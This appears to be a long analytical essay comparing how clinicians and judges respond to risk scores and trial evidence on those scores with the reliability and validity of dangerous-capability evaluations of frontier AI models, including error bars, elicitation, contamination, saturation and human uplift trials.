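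Convenience may explain part of the difference. In the British survey, 92% of doctors whose software included QRISK, which estimates the risk of a future heart attack or stroke, used it in most or all relevant cases. Among the other doctors, the figure works out at 56%. The kind of decision probably matters too. A family doctor considering a cholesterol drug for a healthy-looking 60-year-old has few symptoms to go on, so a score adds a lot. A cardiologist treating a patient in pain has a heart trace, a troponin result and a strong first impression. *Knowledge, Use, and Barriers in Dyslipidemia Management*, a 2026 survey, found that even for patients who did not yet have cardiovascular disease, about 80% of family doctors routinely used a risk score, compared with 29% of cardiologists.

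### Kentucky's judges

Courts provide a useful comparison because the US state of Kentucky changed its rules on a known date. When someone is arrested there, a judge decides on what terms they can leave jail before trial, and often requires them to post money first. The state has used a risk assessment for these decisions since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges’ decisions about bail*, the version in use from March 2011 classed a score of 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24, the maximum, as high.

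In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The legal scholar Megan Stevenson reported in 2018 that judges changed how they set bail but that releases rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

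Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked more closely at 2011 to 2013. The law had changed the recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones, so Albright compared how bail changed in the two groups. Decisions not to demand money rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding of a small rise in releases, because many defendants can post the money and would have gone free anyway. Albright's data also stop two years after the law took effect, which left less time for the effect to fade.

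Albright's evidence suggests that the judges were responding to the recommendation and not just to the score. Most of them already had the score before June 2011, and Albright estimates that they were using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright attributes a 30 to 40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation alone, for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, although the "low risk" label gave judges no new information about them.

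Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone against advice is responsible if that person commits a crime, but a judge who followed an official recommendation shares the responsibility with whoever wrote it. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to follow a score, not just record it, if the score comes with an instruction. This may help explain why a score in a chart has so little effect on treatment. A GRACE total of 150 does not protect a doctor from blame for sending a frail 85-year-old to angiography unless the hospital has also said that patients above 140 should go.

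The fading that Stevenson found also shows that an audit's result can depend on when it is done. Someone auditing Kentucky's courts in the first months would have concluded that the law worked, but several years later might have concluded that judges ignored it. Carvalhal and colleagues combined seven years of admissions, so their average could have missed an early effect of GRACE that later wore off.

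### What an audit cannot show

An audit shows what doctors did when they had a score, but not what they would have done without it. This limitation matters most when the audit finds no relationship between score and treatment, as the Brazilian one did. Carvalhal and colleagues and Engel and colleagues both cite earlier studies in which high-risk heart patients received less aggressive treatment than low-risk ones. Suppose the Brazilian doctors had the same tendency. The table compares the rates Carvalhal and colleagues reported with invented rates for two versions of the unit without GRACE.

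| Risk band | Early angiography with GRACE (reported) | Without GRACE, if the score had no effect | Without GRACE, if the score corrected a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Intermediate | 77% | 77% | 70% |
| High | 73% | 73% | 50% |

In the last column, GRACE has raised the rate for high-risk patients by 23 percentage points, which would be a large success, while in the middle column it has had no effect. The charts would look the same in both cases. The simpler reading is that GRACE had little effect, because a large effect would produce these charts only if the score happened to cancel out the doctors' bias almost exactly. But the audit alone can't rule out that coincidence.

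The Baltimore audit has the same weakness. Having to record a risk level may have reminded doctors to think about clots, and so led them to prescribe more blood thinners to everyone. If so, the form changed treatment a great deal, even though the level doctors entered mattered much less. Chaudhary and colleagues could not check this because they had no records from a time or a ward without the form.

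Albright's method for estimating how often judges used risk levels could also be applied to ordinary patient records. Albright looked at the line between 5 and 6 points, where the label changed from low to moderate but the recommended action did not. Defendants just on either side of the line are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in how judges treated them must come mostly from the label. An auditor could look for a similar jump in the rate of angiography at a GRACE score of 140. The rate should change smoothly from 135 to 145 if doctors were responding only to the patient's condition, but jump at 140 if they were using the cut-off.

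The method needs many patients with scores close to the cut-off. Given the spread of scores in the Brazilian unit, only about 50 of the 570 patients would have scored within five points of 140. With so few, a step at the cut-off would have to be more than about 25 percentage points high to be distinguishable from chance. The method would also miss a doctor who considered the numerical score but ignored the cut-off. Carvalhal and colleagues regard their result as a hypothesis and recommend testing it in a trial that gives doctors the GRACE score for some patients and not for others.

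## Trials that gave clinicians a score or took one away

Carvalhal and colleagues recommended a trial for GRACE. Researchers in Dundee had already run a similar trial of a different score in a diabetes clinic. Later trials added advice to the score, and two Australian trials took a score away from clinicians.

### Scores shown without advice

In *Controlled trial of effect of documented cardiovascular risk scores on prescribing*, Hall, Jung and Leese (2003) calculated the five-year risk of a cardiovascular event for 323 patients with type 2 diabetes. They wrote the score at the front of the notes for 162 patients and left it out for the other 161. The six doctors who treated both groups did not know a study was under way.

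Doctors changed blood pressure drugs for 16% of the patients with a score in their notes and 10% of those without one. For cholesterol drugs the figures were 12% and 9%, and for diabetes treatment 42% and 36%. Chance could explain all three differences, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. For blood pressure drugs, the true effect of the score could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 13. Each doctor also saw patients from both groups, so seeing scores for some patients may have made them think more about heart risk in the others.

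About half the patients had a risk above 20%. Among them, doctors prescribed blood pressure and cholesterol drugs more often when the score was in the notes, which Hall and colleagues attribute to the score. This fits the threshold model, since a low score gives a doctor no reason to add a drug. But a difference in one subgroup is weaker evidence than a difference across the whole trial, and Hall and colleagues call their work a pilot study. They also allocated patients alternately instead of at random, and did not check whether patients' health improved.

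A much larger trial, REVEAL-HF, found no effect. It randomised 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, 2022). For 1,590 of them, the electronic record showed clinicians the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. The estimate appeared as clinicians entered orders, with a coloured bar running from very low to very high risk (MDedge, *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes*, 2021).

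In the alert group, 38.9% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% of the others. The groups did not differ significantly in discharge prescriptions, defibrillator implants or palliative care referrals. Among patients in the "high" risk band, clinicians referred fewer to palliative care when they had the alert (15.6% against 23.4%), though MDedge reports that this difference could also be due to chance.

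The estimate ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74, but it seems to have been much too low. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that 25.1% of patients had an estimated risk below 5%, 48.7% of 5 to 15%, and 20% of 15 to 30%. Even if every patient's risk had been at the top of their band, and the remaining 6% had been certain to die, only about 21% of patients would have been expected to die within a year. Physician's Weekly reports that 26 to 27% did. The AUC measures only ranking, so it can't reveal this error. If these figures are right, the alert classified about three quarters of a very sick group as low or very low risk, which gave clinicians little reason to do more.

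Clinicians could respond to the alert by rating its estimate, and 63.6% of responses were "not sure". Ahmad acknowledged that many clinicians may pay little attention to alerts. But even if clinicians had trusted the estimate, it would not have shown them which treatment to change. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that their results suggest "a limited utility of an information-alone approach".

### Chest pain scores with advice attached

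The HEART score gives up to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart trace, age, risk factors and troponin. In *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017) advised doctors to send patients with 3 points or fewer home without further tests, admit those with 4 to 6 for observation, and arrange prompt invasive treatment for those with 7 or more. Doctors could overrule the advice, and the researchers asked for their reasons when they did.

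All nine Dutch hospitals in the trial began with usual care, during which researchers told doctors not to calculate the score. Every six weeks, another randomly chosen hospital switched to using it. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each hospital with itself, but they must adjust for changes over time because the usual-care patients mostly came earlier. Doctors sent home 34.8% of patients within four hours when they used the score and 30.9% when they did not. Adjusting for time and for differences between hospitals reduced the gap from about 4 percentage points to 0.7, with a plausible range from −5.6 to 7.0.

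The score appeared safe. Within six weeks, 18.9% of the 1,821 patients in the HEART periods had a major cardiac event, compared with 22.2% of the 1,827 in usual care. These events included heart attacks, unstable angina, procedures to open an artery and deaths. After adjustment, the rate was 1.3 percentage points lower with the score. At worst, it was about 2.1 points higher, which was within the 3-point increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

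Doctors departed from the advice for 41% of the 715 low-risk patients, mostly by observing them for longer or repeating the troponin test, and for 12% of the 190 high-risk patients. Doctors who feared blame would behave like this, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because any extra test counted as a departure for a low-risk patient, whereas a doctor departed from the advice for a high-risk patient only by doing no further tests.

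Few of the departures resembled Meehl's broken leg. Doctors gave no reason for 55% of those involving low-risk patients and cited intuition for another 24%. They explained only 11% by saying that another diagnosis was more likely. Some of the departures were probably still right. Of the 67 low-risk patients doctors admitted, 7 had a heart problem and 18 had some other illness, such as an inflamed bile duct.

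One patient scored as low-risk died four weeks later of an unknown cause. The doctor had given this patient 3 points, but age and a previous stroke should have brought the total to at least 4, which calls for admission. It's unclear whether admission would have made any difference.

If doctors had sent every low-risk patient home within four hours, 51% of patients in the HEART periods would have left that quickly instead of 35%. The score could therefore have changed practice, and doctors' caution may explain much of why it did not. Poldervaart told ACEP Now that the effect would probably grow as doctors gained confidence in the score. It may, but the effect of the bail recommendations in Kentucky faded over time.

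A trial at one hospital in North Carolina got a much larger effect from a modified version called the HEART Pathway. It adds a second troponin test three hours after the patient arrives, and recommends discharge only if the score is 3 or less and both tests are negative. The researchers randomly assigned 282 patients to the pathway or to usual care, 141 in each group:

| | HEART Pathway | Usual care |
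|---|---|---|
| Discharged from the emergency department without a stress test or heart imaging | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| Stress test, heart imaging or angiography within 30 days | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Typical stay | 9.9 hours | 21.9 hours |

Doctors did not follow the advice for 29% of low-risk patients. None of the 66 low-risk patients died, had a heart attack or needed an artery opened within 30 days, but with so few patients, the true risk could still be 4 or 5%.

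The second test may help explain the better result. In the Dutch trial, 58% of the departures for low-risk patients included a repeat troponin test. A cautious American doctor could get the reassurance of a repeat test while still following the pathway. The trial also gave doctors more support than usual. Research staff handed them the heart trace and a worksheet, and a second doctor rescored each patient.

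The American hospital also had more unnecessary testing to cut. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023), a critique by an emergency doctor, argues that the same pathway would increase testing in a department that already tests few patients. Its best evidence concerns a rule for scanning children with head injuries. In one place that introduced the rule, the share of children scanned fell from 21% to 15%, but in an Italian study it was 7.3% before the rule and 8.4% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

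Mahler, Lenoir and colleagues (2018) later studied the HEART Pathway in routine use, in *Safely Identifying Emergency Department Patients With Acute Chest Pain for Early Discharge*. Crawford, in *Safety and Efficacy of HEART Score Use in the ED*, reports that hospital admissions were lower after the pathway was introduced. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the pathway's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period.

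The *Henry Ford HEART Score Randomized Trial*, run in Michigan, randomly assigned 105 patients with a modified HEART score of 3 or less to early discharge or to an observation unit for a stress test. Early discharge shortened stays and lowered charges. The trial shows what a hospital gains when doctors act on a low score, but not whether seeing a low score makes them act, because it randomised the action rather than the score.

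### The same strategy for heads and necks

Canadian researchers used almost the same strategy to implement two rules in the same emergency departments. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues) evaluates a rule for deciding which injured patients need neck imaging. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw, 2010) evaluates one for deciding which patients with minor head injuries need a CT scan. Both rules are checklists of warning signs, and a patient with none of the signs does not need imaging.

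In each trial, the researchers matched 12 hospitals in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to introduce the rule. Doctors there agreed to follow it and attended a one-hour teaching session. To order a scan, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. The other hospitals carried on as before. The researchers compared the year before the change with the year after.

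| | Head | Neck |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,531 | 11,824 |
| Imaging at hospitals with the rule | 62.8%, rising to 76.2% | 61.7%, falling to 53.3% |
| Imaging at the other hospitals | 67.5%, rising to 74.1% | 52.8%, rising to 58.9% |
| Lowest rate the researchers had thought possible | 62.4% | 55.9% |
| Scans ordered although the rule was negative | 141, from 909 completed forms | 40, from 1,672 completed forms |

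Neither trial found a missed serious injury. The neck rule clearly reduced imaging, but the head rule did not. Scanning rose by about 7 percentage points more at hospitals that introduced the head rule than at those that did not, though this difference could be due to chance. Morgenstern concludes that the head rule "definitively does not help" and may do harm. That is too strong for a trial with six hospitals in each group, especially as results varied so much between hospitals. Among those with the rule, scanning rose from 62.0% to 83.2% in community hospitals and from 63.3% to 71.4% in teaching hospitals.

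The head rule had little room to reduce scanning, because doctors were already close to the lowest rate the researchers had thought possible. This explains why scanning did not fall, but not why it rose. Overrides don't fully explain the rise, because the rate would still have been about 67% without the 141 scans that doctors ordered despite a negative result. Some doctors misread the rule, most often by counting an accident as dangerous when it did not meet the rule's definition, which would make a scan seem necessary.

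Convenience may also have discouraged doctors from following the head rule and encouraged them to follow the neck rule. Doctors told the researchers that when the department was crowded, they scanned heads because they expected it to get patients home sooner. But a patient waiting for neck imaging may lie in a rigid collar on a board for hours, so a doctor who skips the imaging frees a bed.

The effect on neck imaging also lasted. The researchers withdrew the reminders and kept collecting data for another year without telling the hospitals. Imaging stayed at 53.1% where doctors had used the rule and rose to 61.7% elsewhere. Doctors also kept using the head rule, despite its trial. Morgenstern (2023), in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, asks why so many still use it more than a decade later.

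### Taking the score off the form

Removing a score tests more directly whether anyone needs it. Staff at a group of Australian private hospitals used to give every adult a fall-risk score from 0 to 10 on admission, using a form that linked the score to a list of precautions. In *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)*, Morris, Haines and colleagues randomly chose five of ten hospitals to drop the score. Staff there kept a list of precautions and used their own judgement to choose from it.

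Over three months, the hospitals without the score had 228 falls in 73,392 bed days, or 3.11 per 1,000. The hospitals that kept it had 191 falls in 49,784 bed days, or 3.84 per 1,000. After adjusting for each hospital's earlier fall rate, the researchers estimated that dropping the score led to between 1.61 fewer and 0.42 more falls per 1,000 bed days. They had agreed in advance to accept an increase of up to 2 per 1,000. That limit was generous, since it would have allowed falls to rise by about half, but the result was also within a limit of 1.

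In one analysis, falls were 22% lower in the hospitals that dropped the score than in those that kept it. Removing the score may not be the reason, because the hospitals that kept it had older patients. Their mean patient ages averaged about 68, compared with 61 in the hospitals that dropped it. Adjusting for earlier fall rates should account for some of this difference, but with only ten hospitals it may not account for all of it. Staff in the hospitals that dropped the score were also trained in the new procedure, and that training may have reduced falls by itself.

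Morris and colleagues planned to measure how much time staff saved. They stopped measuring after five clinicians had completed 25 ratings with each form, because they worried that being timed would change how people worked, so the trial provides no estimate. In an earlier stepped-wedge trial, *Falls risk score removal does not impact inpatient falls* (2020), Jellett, Williams and colleagues removed a score from nine hospital units. According to the review *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, the rate of falls did not change and staff saved time.

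The score probably made little difference because most patients should get the precautions anyway. *Educating health professionals to optimise falls screening in hospitals* cites NICE's advice to regard every inpatient aged 65 or over as at risk of falling, and not to use prediction tools. Putting a walking aid within reach takes almost no effort, so few scores could justify leaving it out. But Morris and colleagues did not report which precautions staff chose, so we can't tell from their trial whether decisions changed. The trial also doesn't show what would happen if a hospital removed the list as well.

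Clinicians have continued to use risk scores despite these trials. *Characteristics and consequences of falls, and preventive interventions in hospitalised patients*, a 2026 cohort study, used the scored tool that is still recommended nationally for elderly patients in the country where the study took place. In earlier research, that tool rated only 26% of the people who did not fall as low risk.

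### Does attached advice make the difference?

| Trial | What clinicians received | Effect on decisions | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Score in the notes | No clear change overall, more drugs for high-risk patients | Not measured |
| REVEAL-HF | Alert with a risk estimate | No change found | No change found |
| Dutch HEART trial | Score with advice | No clear change in early discharge | No worse than the agreed limit |
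| HEART Pathway | Score and second troponin test with advice | Early discharge rose by 21 points | No missed events, but few patients |
| Canadian head trial | Rule on the scan request | No reduction in scans | No missed injuries |
| Canadian neck trial | Rule on the scan request | Imaging fell by 8 points, and rose by 6 elsewhere | No missed injuries |
| Australian falls trial | Score removed, list of precautions kept | Not reported | Falls no more common |

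Two of the four trials that tied a score or rule to an action clearly changed decisions, while neither of the two that only showed clinicians a score changed decisions across all patients. This slightly favours attaching advice to a score. But the trials differ in disease, country and decade, and none compared a score alone with the same score plus advice. Albright's study of Kentucky judges comes closer to that comparison and gives better evidence that advice can affect decisions.

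The Canadian trials show that advice does not always change what doctors do. The same kind of instruction on the same kind of form changed how doctors at the same hospitals handled neck injuries but not head injuries. AI safety frameworks also attach an action to a threshold, and the head-injury trial is a reason not to assume that people will take that action.

Whether doctors had an easy next step may explain the results better. The HEART Pathway allowed a second blood test before discharge, and the neck rule let doctors remove patients' collars. Following the score in the Dutch trial meant sending patients home with less testing than many doctors wanted, and following the head rule meant giving up a quick scan. However, this explanation comes from looking at the results afterwards, and the two successful trials also had more room for improvement than the head trial.

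None of the trials tested whether it helps to make a named person responsible for responding. In REVEAL-HF, the median was nine alerts per patient and five per clinician, so several clinicians often saw the same patient's estimate and each could leave it to someone else. *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts* (Garner, Lunt and colleagues, 2022) describes a Liverpool study in which high-risk alerts from patients' implanted heart devices went to local heart failure teams, who then contacted the patients. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether assigning the alerts to a team made a difference.

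Two other uncontrolled studies suggest that clinicians respond when they learn something new from an alert. Both used HeartLogic, an algorithm that combines readings from an implanted device to warn of worsening heart failure. In *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring*, 48 of 100 alerts pointed to a real problem the clinician had not known about, and clinicians acted on 43 of those. In a 2025 French study, *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients*, fewer than half of the alerts led to a change in treatment, mainly because clinicians found the patient was stable or improving. An auditor who counted only changes in treatment would record the other alerts as ignored, even though a clinician had checked the patient.

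## Measurement studies of dangerous-capability scores

Researchers had checked GRACE's predictions against the records of thousands of patients before anyone tested whether it changed treatment. Dangerous-capability scores have been checked far less. A company should let such a score influence a release only if the same model would get roughly the same score when retested, and if a high score indicates danger. Much of the evidence on repeatability comes from ordinary tests of coding and reasoning, because companies keep many of the dangerous-capability tasks private.

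### Same model, same tasks, different score

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. When a model works as an agent, using software tools, small differences can grow over many steps. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in one run and 25.2% in another. These agents used freely downloadable models much weaker than today's best, so the size of the variation may not carry over to stronger models.

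How much a model's inconsistency matters depends on the danger. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on an average try, 53% at least once in five tries, and 16% on all five. The 53% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can easily retry a computer intrusion. The 16% better describes the position of someone who relies on a model for every step of a long laboratory procedure and can't tell which step is wrong.

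Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. A stricter measure requires a model to get all four right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

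If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The higher figure means that mistakes concentrate on particular questions, which a model gets wrong again and again. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions the model failed on every try, and half from inconsistency. Averaging over more runs deals only with the inconsistency. (Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had tripped up at least one model, so these failure rates are not typical of everyday use.)

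Clinical researchers often measure repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which plays a similar role to kappa. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports it for two OpenAI models, now outdated, on the hardest level of a test of general assistants. GPT-4o solved 6.6% of the tasks and had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 solved 44.2% and had one of 0.63. The 0.30 probably makes GPT-4o look more erratic than it was. When a model fails almost every task, its results differ little between tasks, which lowers the statistic just as a rare category lowers kappa.

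### An error bar for 14 out of 20

Suppose a model completes 14 of 20 hacking tasks. Its success rate is 70%, but another 20 tasks of the same kind might have given a different figure. The usual error bar starts from the standard error, which estimates how much the rate would vary from one set of 20 to the next:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) = 0.102

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 50% to 90%.

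Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method usually gives ranges that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. It breaks down completely if the model completes all 20 tasks. The standard error is then zero, as though the model could never fail. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which contains every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Let *p* be the observed rate, *n* the number of tasks and *z* 1.96:

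centre = (*p* + *z*²/(2*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.796 / 1.192 = 0.668

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) = 1.644 × 0.1136 = 0.187

The range therefore runs from 48% to about 85%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on real and simulated data and also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail tests.

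| Result | Usual method | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 140 of 200 | 64% to 76% | 63% to 76% |

If a company had set its threshold at 80% of tasks, a result of 14 out of 20 would not show that the model was below it. To reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way, the company would need about 320 tasks.

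*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the tasks in a test from its accuracy on all tasks of that kind. Repeating the same 20 tasks makes the estimate of the first more precise, but the estimate of the second also depends on which tasks were in the test. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a particular test even when there is no clear evidence that it is better in general. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of 400 attempts, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 tasks 40 times each.

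Error bars of this kind do not account for wrong test settings, a badly chosen set of tasks or mistakes in the answer key.

### Elicitation and tools

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers work to draw out its ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example from a task in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had to make a piece of code run faster. The testers used two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold gain with eight hours of work and a 300-fold gain with 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the model from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark.

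Scores also depend on how much time and computing a model is allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reproduces a chart from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. The newest models get much further through an attack as their budget rises from one million tokens (words or pieces of words) towards 100 million, so a tester who stopped at one million would have missed most of that ability. On Humanity's First Exam, letting Claude Sonnet 5.5 reason for longer raised its consistency score from 35% to 68%.

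Weak elicitation can understate a model's ability but not overstate it, so testers often describe their results as lower bounds. Outside testers have the most trouble avoiding weak elicitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that with more time and access, testers would miss fewer dangers and also raise fewer false alarms, because they could repeat tests that gave doubtful results.

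Two testers can disagree about whether a model has the ability that defines a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Different targets, tools or amounts of expert help could explain the conflict. Someone who read only one of these reports would think the answer was more settled than it is.

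### Which version of the model?

Companies test several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot, to estimate the most the model could do. This is cautious, but it also picks out lucky runs. Suppose five equally able snapshots each have a true success rate of 70% on 20 tasks. The best of the five will score about 82% on average. That result would not be comparable with a rival's score from a single snapshot.

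Anthropic ran its slower tests, in which people worked with the model, on an earlier snapshot. It judged from the automated scores that this snapshot was about as capable as the final one in the ways that matter for risk. That may be right, but it means that applying the human test results to the final model depends on the automated scores.

Later versions of a model can also score differently. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts about a month later. Chance could easily explain this difference. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which is better evidence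 of improvement because no model had completed it before.

### Experts as graders

Many biology tests have no answer key, so companies rely on experts. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test how useful Mythos Preview is for biological weapons and grade its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The median grade was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

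Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The panel's median was exactly 2, so a slightly stricter panel could have put it below the cut-off. Each expert held their own conversations with the model, so if one gave a 2 and another a 3, they might have judged the same help differently or received different help. Clinical reliability studies avoid this problem by having two raters examine the same patient.

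*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on marking spoken exams with AI, cites research on a British clinical examination in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

Written answer keys have errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%, and one that scored much higher would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key. Anthropic also found that its scoring of a hacking test had marked some successful attempts as failures.

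### Answers the model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include test questions and their solutions. This contamination raises a score without a matching rise in ability, because the model can repeat a published answer that it could not have worked out.

OpenAI faced this problem with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. It reports that Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by noze, gives Astra's score on the newer set as 39.0%.

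The score may have fallen from 100% to 39% because published answers had inflated the first score, because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, or both. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty. With only 20 flaws, the 39% is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Even if published answers inflated the first score, Astra can exploit some flaws without a published solution. While working on the newer set, it found and used two that nobody had reported.

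The best protection is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Anthropic similarly used unpublished sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics to test biological sequence design. Mythos Preview's average result placed it in the top quarter of the 57 specialists who had taken the same test. However, outside researchers cannot check secret questions for mistakes like those in the physics answers.

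### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public set, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts, so a more capable model could not have scored higher.

Saturation matters most for tests that companies use to rule out danger. If a model fails tasks that a dangerous model would have to manage, the failure is good evidence that it is below the threshold. Success is much weaker evidence that the model is above it, since a model may manage all the component tasks and still be unable to combine them. A company can therefore no longer use a saturated test to rule out danger, but the high score does not prove that the model is dangerous.

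Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its card, where it writes that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". The company says it therefore relies more on trends, which it calls highly noisy, and on reports from its staff, which it calls inherently subjective.

To see whether progress was speeding up, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one scale and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts divided the two periods. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, which lies inside that range. However, the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human researchers. Anthropic also asked 18 staff whether the model could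 already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and one said yes. With a sample that small, the share of staff who hold that view could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26% (95% Wilson interval).

Harder tests help only temporarily. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ExploitBench as saturated, along with a set of very difficult mathematics problems and a test of puzzle-like games.

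### From a test score to real harm

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found that many benchmarks did not clearly define the ability they were testing, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Dangerous-capability tests have a further difficulty, because they concern catastrophes that depend on much more than the model.

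In biology, a high test score can greatly overstate a model's ability. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 22%. But experts who probed the model found that it proposed needlessly complicated methods, could not reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, and seldom challenged a mistaken assumption.

A human uplift trial comes closer to measuring the real danger because it tests what people can do with a model's help. One group works on a task with the model, another works with only the internet, and experts compare the results. Trials of the HEART score similarly tested what doctors did with the score, not just whether it was accurate.

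In Anthropic's trial, biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Help available | People | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But even their best protocol had two critical errors, so their average was not below 1.8, the level Anthropic had decided would be notable. Such small trials are also noisy. In the table, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three.

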